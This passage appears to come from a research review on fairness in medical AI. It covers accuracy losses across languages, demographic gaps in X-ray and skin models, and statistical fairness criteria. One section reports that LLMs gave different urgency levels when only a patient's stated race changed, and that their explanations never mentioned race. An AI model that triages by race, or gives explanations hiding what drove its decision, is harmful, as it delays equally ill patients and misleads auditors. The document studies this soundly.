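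The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinician's and often added details, so wording might not be the only cause. Even on the 84 financial versions that included the entire original case, accuracy was 6.8 points lower than on the clinician's version, a drop that distracting details could explain but missing facts can't.

Singh and colleagues also asked 11 of the models to rewrite each patient's account in clinical prose before answering. This cut the loss of accuracy from 9.8 to 4.7 points, which suggests that the models had more medical knowledge than they used in their first answers. But the rewriting also introduced errors. About a third of the rewritten accounts gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated.

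The study used synthetic voices and didn't test frontier models or other languages. It therefore can't show how much accuracy a current chatbot would lose with real patients, or whether the loss would be larger in Hausa.

### What translation leaves unchanged

Accuracy on translated exam questions can overstate a model's accuracy with patients because the questions keep their textbook wording. "No hallucinations" is just as clear in a good Swahili translation, but a Swahili-speaking patient might describe the same thing quite differently. The translated dementia transcripts discussed earlier have a similar problem because they preserve what an English speaker said.

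Translated test questions also keep the guidelines of the country where they were written. A model that has learned the American categories of high blood pressure could answer a translated American question correctly but give a Japanese patient advice that conflicts with Japanese guidelines.

Models' ability to name real clinical guidelines varies by country. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), GPT-5 did this better than models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba for most regions, but not for mainland China. No model named real guidelines more than 60% of the time for any region or organisation.

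A translated test can also be too harsh when it grades answers by foreign guidelines. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) compared two Japanese versions of 79 health consultations from HealthBench, a test that scores answers against checklists written by doctors. One version was a machine translation, and the other had been adapted by Japanese doctors to local medicines, guidelines and services.

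In one consultation about sudden chest pain, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The translated checklist required a Brazilian number, so the answer scored 0.51 out of 1. The same answer scored 0.84 on the adapted checklist. Across all 18 models, none of the 54 answers met the translated requirement about calling an ambulance, while 48 met the adapted one.

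This was an extreme case, but the problem was common. When the researchers graded identical answers with both checklists, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the reworded requirements. Regrading against unchanged requirements altered 7.3% of verdicts, so random variation in grading explains only some of the changes after rewording.

The average score rose slightly, from 0.424 to 0.451, and the ranking of the models stayed much the same. But the strongest models gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 0.535 to 0.613, while the small open model Qwen3-8B fell from 0.338 to 0.317, which could be due to chance. So the translated test seems to have understated the difference between these two models. The scores don't show how much accuracy either model loses relative to English, because Hisada and colleagues tested them only in Japanese.

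Testing models on real local cases avoids the problem of foreign exam questions. In *Beyond English benchmarks*, Souza, Melo and colleagues (2026) collected 2,892 case reports from Brazilian medical journals and gave four models the same cases in Portuguese and English. The models' diagnostic accuracy was 7.5 to 12.1 percentage points higher in English. In HealMed, the average loss in Portuguese was less than four points. Language may matter more when models have to produce a diagnosis rather than choose from a list, although the two studies also tested different models.

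Most of the models showed no clear difference between the languages in listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests or planning treatment. Souza and colleagues take this as a sign that language affects factual recall more than reasoning. They may be right, but the models chose tests so badly in both languages, with F1 scores below 0.10, that any gap on that task had to be small.

### Tests with health workers and patients

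In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked 101 community health workers in Rwanda to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. Experts then rated answers from five models and from local doctors and nurses on 11 criteria, giving up to 5 points for each.

Four of the models scored an average of 0.15 points lower in Kinyarwanda than in English, but still scored higher than the local clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron-70B, gave unusable answers in Kinyarwanda. The experts rated 401 questions in English and a different 105 in Kinyarwanda, so the difference in questions may explain some of the small drop.

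The comparison with clinicians may overstate the models' accuracy. Nurses had already removed unclear or incomplete questions, and the experts seemed to prefer the models' longer answers. Good written answers also don't guarantee better care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a Kenyan trial with 9,691 patients. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had help from a language model and 2.0% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial did not compare languages, so it can't show whether language affected the result.

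A randomised trial in China gives more direct evidence that a chatbot can be useful outside English. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, assigned 2,069 patients either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the appointment. The chatbot asked about their symptoms and wrote a report for the specialist. Patients who used it on their own had 28.7% shorter consultations and found it easier to communicate with the doctor.

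The chatbot's suggested diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 67% of cases. The two rarely conflicted, but in many of the remaining cases the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. The trial had no English-speaking group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot is less accurate in Chinese than in English.

*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a planned study in Rwanda that will use recordings of real consultations in Kinyarwanda. Software will translate them into English, and a language model will then suggest a diagnosis and treatment. Local doctors will judge the suggestions, which could be wrong because of translation errors or gaps in the model's medical knowledge.

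## What gaps between patient groups have been found in medical imaging and risk prediction?

Models that detect disease on chest X-rays tend to miss it more often in young adults, women and Black patients than in other groups. The gaps between age groups are often the largest, sometimes 30 percentage points or more. Other tests have found gaps of only a few points, or none distinguishable from chance. Researchers have traced these gaps to causes including too few examples of a group, biased labels and differences between hospitals.

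### How many women does a model need to see?

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 chest diseases and varied the share of women in the training data from 0% to 100%. They used a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The men's and women's images included the same number of cases of each disease, so differences in disease frequency can't explain the results.

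Models trained on images from only one sex did worse on patients of the other sex. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with a balanced dataset.

With an even split, however, the models did about as well on women as models trained only on women. Half of the women's images could apparently be replaced with men's without measurably worse results for women. A model seems to learn a lot about one sex from images of the other, as long as it has enough examples of both. The same pattern appeared in a second dataset and with two other types of neural network.

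Men are sometimes the disadvantaged sex. *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection* (2023) reports that AI detected the disease from brain scans less well in men.

### Dark skin and uncommon diseases

Daneshjou, Voldrahalli and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, tested skin-disease models on a new set of photographs that included many people with dark skin and many uncommon diseases. According to *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations*, the set has 656 images from Stanford's clinics. A pathologist had confirmed each diagnosis. The models' AUCs were 29% to 40% lower than in their original tests. A relative drop of that size would lower an AUC of 0.90 to between 0.54 and 0.64.

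This fall is much larger than the usual gap between light and dark skin. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) combined the results of several studies and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. Much of the fall in Daneshjou's test therefore probably had other causes, such as the uncommon diseases it included.

*Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) reports that the best algorithm in a 2019 skin-image challenge had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on familiar kinds of images, but 58.8% on a set designed to be more like clinical practice. Diagnoses absent from the training data were particularly difficult.

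Daneshjou and colleagues also tried training methods meant to make models more robust, but these did not correct the bias without diverse training images. Further training on diverse images reduced the gap.

General-purpose chatbots may have a similar problem. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) reports a test of GPT-4o, now an old model. Its accuracy on melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, was 71% for the lightest skin types and 42% for the darkest. The published sensitivities (the share of melanomas detected) were 100% and 43%, but their wide margins of error match results of only five out of five and three out of seven. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often the model misses melanomas. With so few melanomas, most of the accuracy gap probably came from harmless lesions that the model misclassified.

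The patient groups in these studies are also imprecisely defined. Researchers usually sort patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026) points out that this scale was not designed as a general measure of skin tone.

### When the label is wrong

More data can't fix a model trained to predict the wrong thing. The best-known example, from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues, is an algorithm that many US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for how much care they needed. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* (2026) recounts that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients.

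For example, suppose two groups are equally ill, but patients in group A cost $10,000 a year and those in group B cost $7,000, because group B has worse access to care. A hospital offers extra help to anyone with a predicted cost above $8,000. A model that predicts every patient's cost perfectly would select everyone in group A and nobody in group B.

A test of this model against actual costs would find no errors in either group. Detecting the problem would require comparing the predictions with a direct measure of illness. Diagnosing dementia partly from MMSE scores carries a similar risk.

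### Who gets missed on a chest X-ray?

A false "all clear" is especially harmful if a hospital uses a model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, therefore measured how often models labelled an X-ray "no finding" when the patient had a disease. This miss rate equals one minus sensitivity. They trained models on three American datasets separately and on all three combined (707,626 images).

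| Training and test data | Sex with the higher miss rate | Age group with the highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | Women | Under 20 |
| CheXpert (Stanford) | Women | 20 to 40 |
| NIH (Bethesda) | Men | Over 80 |
| All three | Women | Under 20 |

In the Boston data, which also included race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in Black and Hispanic patients and in those with Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups often had even higher miss rates. For example, the models missed disease more often in Hispanic women than in white women.

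The NIH results may differ because the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying. The result for people over 80 is also uncertain because the test data included only 37 healthy X-rays from that age group.

In general, groups whose disease was missed more often had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the models labeled these patients healthy too often. If their images had just been harder to classify, both kinds of error should have been more common. The pattern looks like the result of a misplaced threshold. A model might learn to give young people lower scores because they are rarely ill, and a single threshold for all patients would then miss more of the young people who are ill.

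Separate thresholds for each group could even out the errors, but the researchers say the number of thresholds grows quickly when race, sex, age and insurance are combined, and some of the resulting groups are too small to set a threshold reliably. They add that equalizing error rates may require deliberately worsening the results for one group.

The true gaps could be larger than the measured ones. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, so if a radiologist overlooked a disease, the patient counted as healthy. If radiologists overlook more disease in Black patients, as doctors do with some other conditions, a model that repeats their mistakes would count as correct.

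### Can a model recognise race from an X-ray?

A model may still be able to use a patient's race even when that information is withheld. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can identify patients' self-reported race from several types of medical image. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* (2022), which describes an early version of this work, notes that the models could also identify race in images from other sources. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain the result. The models could still recognise race in images so degraded that experts could not tell they were medical images.

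Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, compared how well a model and radiologists could recognise patients' demographics from X-rays. They chose 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representation of each image. The classifier's AUC was 0.92 for recognising women, 0.94 for people aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients. Three radiologists with more than ten years of experience were good at recognising sex, but only slightly better than chance at recognising race.

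A model can contain information about a patient's age or race without using it to diagnose disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared many chest X-ray models. Those with more information about age in their internal representations also had larger gaps between age groups in how often they wrongly reported "no finding" (a correlation of 0.82). For race and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the correlation was 0.71. You would expect these correlations if the models used age and race as shortcuts, but they don't prove that the models did.

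Removing all group information would be a mistake for some diseases, though. Breast cancer, for example, is far more common in women.

### Does a fair model stay fair at another hospital?

In the same 2024 study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested whether fairness carries over to new hospitals. They trained 3,456 models on X-rays from Boston, using six training methods, and tested them on X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Some methods gave more weight to small groups or to the group with the worst results. Others penalised a model if its internal representation revealed a patient's group.

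In Boston, with standard training, miss rates for an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between people aged 18 to 40 and people over 80. Several methods nearly closed this gap with little loss of overall AUC, although fairer models were often less evenly calibrated across groups.

Elsewhere, the results were unpredictable. Models with a high AUC in Boston generally had a high AUC at the other hospitals too, but this wasn't true of fairness. The researchers examined 16 combinations of a disease and a group characteristic, and checked whether the models with the smallest gaps in Boston also had the smallest gaps elsewhere:

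- In eight combinations, they usually did. For age and pleural effusion, the correlation was 0.98.
- In three, the relationship was weak.
- In five, it was reversed, so choosing the fairest model in Boston would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

A gap can appear at a new hospital even if the model had none before. One model trained at Stanford missed disease about equally often in men and women there. In Boston, its miss rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men. The model got worse for both, but a gap of 3.2 points had opened between them. In general:

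new gap = old gap + change for group 1 − change for group 2

A hospital can't predict the new gap from the old one alone. The same applies to language, since a model might be equally accurate for men and women in English but not in Spanish.

When the researchers chose a model using only the Boston data, picking one that contained little information about patients' groups worked better than picking the one with the smallest gap between groups. They report p-values as low as 10⁻¹¹⁷ for such comparisons, far too small to come from their 42 test settings. They seem to have compared 1,000 random resamples of their results, which can make even a modest difference look certain. This way of choosing a model may still be good, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-values make it appear.

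### Why fairness fails to transfer

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, used two examples to study why a model that is fair in one setting may not be fair in another. The first was a skin-disease model trained on 12,024 American cases. They counted an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three guesses. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the United States, but 12.86 in Colombia.

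The researchers then tested which parts of the data had changed and found that nearly all of them had. The Colombian patients were somewhat older. Eczema and psoriasis were less common among the older women, and other conditions were more common. The images also differed, even between patients of similar age with the same diagnosis. For example, among older women with one common type of harmless growth, the typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States.

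Some of these changes would be harmless on their own for a criterion such as equalised odds. If a new hospital just has more old people or more sick people, sensitivity and the false positive rate within each age group stay the same. In symbols, fairness in this sense is sure to carry over if

P(x | y, a) is the same at both hospitals,

where x is the model's input, y the diagnosis and a the patient's group. A new camera can break this condition, and so can a new language.

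Simple accuracy depends partly on which conditions each group has. If older Colombians happened to have conditions that are harder to recognise, that alone could have widened the accuracy gap.

In their second example, Schrouff and colleagues showed that correcting a model for fairness in one setting can make it less fair in another. They used records from one Boston hospital to predict which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. They trained the model on patients in general medical, surgical and trauma units, then applied it to patients in two heart units. The table shows the largest accuracy gap between age groups before and after they adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalised odds in the general units.

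| | General units | Heart units |
|---|---|---|
| Before the adjustment | 7 points | about 7 points |
| After the adjustment | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |

The original gaps in the general and heart units were similar in size but affected different people. Patients aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions than other age groups in the general units, but more accurate ones in the heart units. An adjustment that helped this group at the expense of others would therefore have been right in the general units but wrong in the heart units. Both types of unit were in the same hospital, so their patients presumably spoke much the same mix of languages.

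### Are newer imaging models fairer?

A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and can perform many tasks. CheXzero, the main model that Yang, Liu and colleagues tested in 2025, learned from X-rays and radiologists' reports on them. To detect pneumonia, it checks whether an image better matches "The patient has pneumonia" or "The patient has no pneumonia". The training images don't need disease labels, so one might hope that the model would avoid some human bias.

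On 666 X-rays from Stanford, the model's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.94 for three conditions, about as good as or better than three radiologists. But its miss rates differed more by age, sex and race than the radiologists' did. If the model's gaps arose only because disease is harder to see in some groups, the radiologists should have had similar gaps.

The comparison may favour the radiologists, though, because other radiologists supplied the correct answers. If radiologists all tend to overlook the same signs in young women, for example, those misses would not count as mistakes.

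The model's accuracy also varied between patient groups on a Spanish dataset. Among 48 findings that it could detect reasonably well, miss rates differed by more than 5 percentage points between men and women for 31, and by more than 20 points between the youngest adults and people over 80 for 45. The age gap was 100 points for breathing tubes in the neck, so the model missed every case in one age group and none in the other. However, only 163 images showed such a tube, and perhaps very few were of young adults.

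CheXzero had smaller gaps between patient groups than a conventional model of similar overall accuracy in Boston, where CheXzero was trained, but generally larger gaps elsewhere. Adding the patient's group to the prompt, as in "the female patient has pneumonia", reduced the gaps for some conditions but not for pneumonia.

Gaps in other types of image can be much smaller. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, reports differences of less than 2 percentage points by age and sex for skin images. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the miss rates of men and women differed by 3 points, but the gap between people aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80 was 43 points.

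### The same patient with a different race

All of these studies compare different people, so the groups may differ in how ill they are or how clear their images are. Another kind of test gives a model the same case twice and changes only the patient's stated race or sex. It measures whether the model treats otherwise identical cases differently, which can happen even if its accuracy is equal across groups. Suppose a patient's correct urgency level is 3 on a five-point scale where 1 is the most urgent. A model that assigns level 2 when the patient is described as Black and level 4 when the patient is described as white is off by one level both times, but the Black patient would be seen sooner.

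*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 286 quiz cases from a radiology journal. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of four races or ethnicities and two sexes. When GPT-5 received a written description of the images, its accuracy was between 80.5% and 82.3% for every combination of group and prompt. All three models did much worse when they had to interpret the images themselves.

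The study found no clear evidence of bias in the models' diagnostic accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models were biased, because 10 of their 216 comparisons between races were statistically significant, but at the 5% level they used, about 11 would be significant by chance even if race had no effect. Four of the 72 comparisons between men and women were significant, and chance would produce between three and four.

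It also can't rule out bias, because the models may have learned some of the answers in training. The journal had published all of the cases by October 2024, and a model that had memorized an answer would give it regardless of the patient's race.

### One word in an emergency record

Changing a patient's stated race can alter a model's decision even when it doesn't affect accuracy. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) took 120 real emergency cases from a hospital database and changed only the word for the patient's race. Five open models assigned each case an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The table shows how often each model gave the Black and white versions of a case different levels, out of 1,440 pairs (12 per case).

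| Model | Black version more urgent | White version more urgent | Pairs that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 80 | 25 | 7.3% |
| Mistral | 127 | 26 | 10.6% |
| MedGemma | 93 | 24 | 8.1% |
| Phi-4 | 63 | 26 | 6.2% |
| Llama | 99 | 11 | 7.6% |

Some of these differences are probably random, because a language model can give different answers to the same text. But random changes should favour each version about equally often. If all 112 changes in favour of the white version were random, about 112 of the 462 in favour of the Black version would be too. That leaves 350 changes in 7,200 pairs, so the race word may have altered the urgency level about 5% of the time.

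The models were about equally accurate for the Black and white versions of the 60 cases with a known correct level. Average errors for the two versions differed by no more than 0.034 levels, so an audit that compared only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue that recommending more urgent care for Black patients because of their race is harmful, even though it sometimes moved the decision closer to the correct level in this sample, where the models tended to underestimate urgency. Emergency departments have limited staff, so moving one patient forward because of their race can delay another who is just as ill. The direction of the bias also differs from the X-ray studies, in which models were more likely to miss disease in Black patients, so a bias found in one task can't be assumed to apply to another.

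The researchers then had five copies of each model discuss the case and reach a joint decision. They tried four arrangements, which differed in whose answers each copy could see. In all 20 combinations of model and arrangement, the versions with a Black patient were still assigned more urgent care on average.

Telling the team to be fair at the final step made little difference, and neither did removing all mention of race at that step. By then, the copies had already assigned urgency levels that carried the bias forward. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. Wang and colleagues also checked 1,983 written explanations from cases where the team's decision had changed with race. None mentioned race, so they would not have helped an auditor.

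Leaving race out of the record from the start makes the two versions identical, so the difference disappears. Doing so hardly affected accuracy. It may not be enough in practice, because other details in a real record can reveal a patient's race.

### Patients with limited English

Hospitals also use models that predict risks, such as an unplanned return to hospital, from patient records. These models could be less accurate for patients who speak little English, because their records may contain less information. Doctors may write down fewer symptoms when a conversation is difficult, and patients who struggle to communicate may visit less often. But few studies appear to have tested these models directly in patients with limited English proficiency.

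One reason may be that studies leave these patients out. *Development of Machine Learning Algorithms for Identifying Patients With Limited Health Literacy* (2024) describes models that identify people who have trouble understanding health information. The researchers approached 924 patients but excluded 81 who were not fluent in English, had impaired vision or needed a sign-language interpreter. In cross-validation on the training data, the models had AUCs between 0.77 and 0.84.

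The most useful predictors included age, education, insurance and how deprived a patient's neighbourhood was. A hospital could easily enter these for a patient who speaks no English and get a score, but the study provides no evidence that the score would be accurate.

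## What does a cross-language test result show about fairness?

If a model scores near chance in a new language, it doesn't work for the people who took the test. Whether it is unfair also depends on who will use it, what its errors do to patients and whether the comparison between the groups was sound. For example, a research model that no clinic uses can't give anyone a wrong diagnosis. Statistical criteria for fairness make the question more precise, but they can conflict with each other when a disease is more common in one group.

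### From a failed test to an unfair tool

Suppose a model trained on English ranks Spanish-speaking patients and healthy controls no better than a coin toss. To conclude that the model is unfair to Spanish speakers, you would need an argument like this:

1. In a sample of Spanish speakers, the model's scores were unrelated to the disease.
2. The scores are therefore not a valid basis for diagnosing people like those in the sample.
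3. Clinics use the model on Spanish speakers, or will do so.
4. Its errors harm those patients.
5. The drop in accuracy comes from the change of language group, not from something else that differed between the two tests.
6. Using the model is therefore unfair to Spanish speakers.

The test supports only steps 1 and 2, and it supports step 2 only for people like those in the sample. A result from one memory clinic in Chile may not apply to Spanish speakers in Madrid or Los Angeles.

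Step 3 is plausible. Pérez-Toro and colleagues write that their pipeline is part of the Toolkit to Examine Lifelike Language, a speech-testing app that several clinics around the world use. But the app may use a different model for each language. The AUC of 0.65 for Spanish speakers would be a fairness problem if the app used the English-trained model to assess them.

Step 4 depends on what happens after a positive result. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied tools that predict whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. She argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A high risk score can lead to a harsher sentence in one setting and to extra support in another. A positive dementia test could likewise lead to months of needless worry or to earlier treatment.

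How much a model harms patients also depends on what they would get without it. The speech models of Pahar and colleagues gave more false alarms to multilingual than to monolingual speakers, but the standard paper test wrongly flagged even more multilingual speakers. Such a model could be unfair to multilingual speakers and still be better for them than the test they get now.

If step 5 is false, patients may still be getting useless results, but for another reason. For example, a faulty microphone at the Spanish-speaking clinic would harm its patients whatever language they spoke, and retraining the model on Spanish might not help them.

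### Is it unfair to sell an untested tool?

Some test developers would reject this separation of validity from fairness. Buros' *2014 Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* summarises the fairness chapter of a rulebook that three American professional associations publish together. The chapter treats fairness as "a fundamental validity issue" at every stage of a test's development and use. ETS, which develops educational tests, also bases its definition of fairness on validity. On this view, a dementia test sold for everyone is already unfair if its scores mean nothing for Spanish speakers.

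The same tradition supports the stronger claim that marketing a tool as general is unfair if nobody has checked whether it works for everyone. *A validity-driven approach to the understanding of the personal and societal burden*, a paper on low back pain, reproduces the rulebook's standard that developers should clearly define the populations for which a test is appropriate. Under NCME's *Code of Fair Testing Practices* (2025), they should also provide evidence on diverse subgroups and make significant efforts to get large enough samples.

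According to Center for Assessment's *Evolving Expectations for Fairness in Testing*, the 1999 edition of the rulebook treated fairness as mostly outside developers' work, and the 2014 edition gave them more responsibility for it. Users must also justify using a test in a way that has not been validated, according to a rule in *Filing 134*, a court document that summarises an earlier edition. A hospital that gives a test labelled "for English speakers" to Spanish speakers therefore can't put all the blame on the developer.

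The stricter view seems right about the company's conduct. Selling an untested tool for general use exposes patients to the risk of errors that the company could have looked for, which is a failure even if a later test finds no gap. But the lack of a test is not evidence that a gap exists, let alone of how large it is or which group it disadvantages.

Developers can't test every possible group, but it is reasonable to expect them to test the groups who will predictably use the tool. In Bradford, where 31% of residents are South Asian, a memory test that nobody has tried on people who also speak Punjabi or Urdu would not meet that standard.

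If a company labels its tool as only for English speakers, it no longer makes a false claim, but Spanish speakers are left without a tool. If the tool leads to earlier diagnosis, this restriction could widen the difference in care between the two groups.

### Three criteria that sound alike

To compare how a tool treats two groups, researchers often use one of these criteria:

- Equalised odds requires the same sensitivity and the same false positive rate in every group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced this criterion, along with a weaker one that for a disease test could mean equal sensitivity alone.
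- Equal predictive value requires that a positive result mean the same in every group. If 40% of the English speakers whom the model flags are sick, 40% of the Spanish speakers whom it flags should be too.
- Calibration within groups requires that predicted risks match the observed frequency of disease in each group separately.

All three seem to require that a test work equally well for everyone. The conflict between them became widely known through COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

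Both were right. Chouldechova showed that the false positive rate (FPR), the precision or predictive value (PPV), and the share p of people who reoffend or are sick must satisfy this equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If an outcome is more common in one group than in another, a test with the same positive predictive value in both groups can't also have the same sensitivity and false positive rate in both. The COMPAS data show such a difference in outcomes, with 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffending.

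The same happens with diseases. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people from each of two language groups, and the disease is twice as common in the first group. The last column shows the results if the clinic raises the second group's threshold until a positive result is equally likely to be correct in both groups. That column assumes normally distributed scores, as in the earlier worked example.

| | First group, 20% sick | Second group, 10% sick, same error rates | Second group, higher threshold |
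|---|---|---|---|
| Sick people flagged | 160 of 200 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |
| Healthy people flagged | 120 of 800 (15%) | 135 of 900 (15%) | 44 of 900 (5%) |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 57% | 37% | 57% |

When the test has the same error rates in both groups, a positive result is less reliable in the second group. Making it as reliable as in the first group would mean missing 41 of the 100 sick people in the second group instead of 20.

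*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for predicted risks, without any threshold. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average predicted risk between the groups for sick people, and equal average predicted risk between the groups for healthy people.

Their proof is short enough to follow with the numbers above. If a model is calibrated, the predicted risks in a group add up to the number of sick people. Let x be the average predicted risk of healthy people and y that of sick people. Then:

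- In the first group, 800x + 200y = 200.
- In the second group, 900x + 100y = 100.

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so the model must predict perfectly. If the disease were equally common in both groups, the two equations would be the same and there would be many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the disease is nearly equally common in both groups. The proof also applies to doctors' estimates.

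Cross-language studies can easily miss this conflict. In Pérez-Toro's study, about half the participants in each language were patients, so equal error rates would have implied almost equal predictive values. In clinics where dementia is more common in one group than in another, the same model could not have both equal error rates and equal predictive values.

The best criterion depends partly on whose interests are at stake. A healthy person deciding whether to take the test should care about the false positive rate, while someone with a positive result will want to know its predictive value. A doctor who bases treatment on the predicted risk needs calibration. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are good first measures for comparing languages, because a difference in disease frequency alone doesn't change them.

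### What does a positive result mean for each group?

Pahar's false positive rates were 13.2% for monolingual speakers and 33.2% for multilingual speakers, so a positive result can be much less reliable for multilingual speakers. Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people from each group, 10% of each group are sick, and the model's sensitivity is 80% for both.

| | Monolingual | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
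| Sick people flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Healthy people flagged | 119 of 900 | 299 of 900 |
| Share of flagged people who are sick | 40% | 21% |

A monolingual speaker with a positive result would have a 40% chance of having dementia, while a multilingual speaker would have only a 21% chance. If doctors noticed this, they might take positive results from multilingual patients less seriously, even when the patient has dementia.

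The equal sensitivity is an assumption, because Pahar and colleagues had no multilingual patients to test. If the model detected every sick multilingual speaker, 25% of those it flagged would be sick. If it could not tell sick multilingual speakers from healthy ones, it would flag both equally often, and 10% of those flagged would be sick. So unless the model does worse than chance, the true figure in this example is between 10% and 25%.

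Sensitivity might not be equal. In the study by Haghbin and colleagues, average sensitivity across three diagnoses was lower for Spanish speakers than for English speakers, though the two groups took the test in different languages. But if the model gives multilingual speakers higher scores whether or not they are sick, it would detect more of their dementia cases.

Pahar's results violate equalised odds whatever the sensitivity is, because one unequal error rate is enough to break it. They could still satisfy equal predictive value. If 22% of the multilingual speakers at the clinic were sick instead of 10%, a positive result would mean a 40% chance of disease in both groups. A hospital that compared only predictive values would find no problem, even though a healthy multilingual speaker was two and a half times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy speaker in the other group.

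### How precisely do we know the gap?

Small samples make it hard to say how much accuracy a model loses. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic*, derived a simple approximation for the uncertainty of an AUC. With m patients, n controls and an AUC of A, the standard error (SE) is:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn)}

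where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of A.

The word-choice model's AUC of 0.64 in Chile is based on 47 patients and 47 controls, which gives a standard error of 0.057 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.53 to 0.75. The model could be almost useless in Spanish or nearly as good as the timing model appeared to be.

The English results are even less certain, because only about 12 patients and 12 controls were in the test group. The table applies the same formula to both languages and to the difference between them:

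| Features | English AUC | Spanish AUC | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 0.79 (0.60 to 0.98) | 0.75 (0.65 to 0.85) | 0.04 (−0.17 to 0.25) |
| Word choice | 0.80 (0.62 to 0.98) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.75) | 0.16 (−0.05 to 0.37) |
| Both | 0.88 (0.74 to 1.00) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) | 0.23 (0.05 to 0.41) |

Only the combined model shows a clear drop in accuracy. The word-choice model might not have lost any, and the timing model might have lost a lot. A small observed gap in a small study is therefore weak evidence that a model is equally accurate for two language groups.

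The Spanish intervals for the timing and word-choice models overlap, yet Pérez-Toro and colleagues found a significant difference between the models (p = 0.015). Both findings can hold because the models scored the same 94 people. An unusually easy or difficult sample would tend to affect both models, and comparing them directly cancels out some of that effect. A comparison between languages doesn't have this advantage because the English and Spanish speakers are different people.

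These intervals are too optimistic because they don't account for the researchers picking the best of 24 settings after seeing the results. They also don't account for any effect of differences between the clinics.

### Why a good model can have unequal scores

Even the best possible model can be less accurate for one group. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) analysed models that make the best possible use of the available data. This did not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of the situations they studied.

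One reason accuracy can differ between languages is case mix, since one group may contain more people who are hard to classify. Suppose a model predicts dementia only from the length of pauses, and the same pauses imply the same risk in English and Spanish. The model correctly classifies 95% of people with very short or very long pauses, who are the easy cases. Among people with medium pauses, 40% have dementia, so the model does best by calling them all healthy, which is right 60% of the time.

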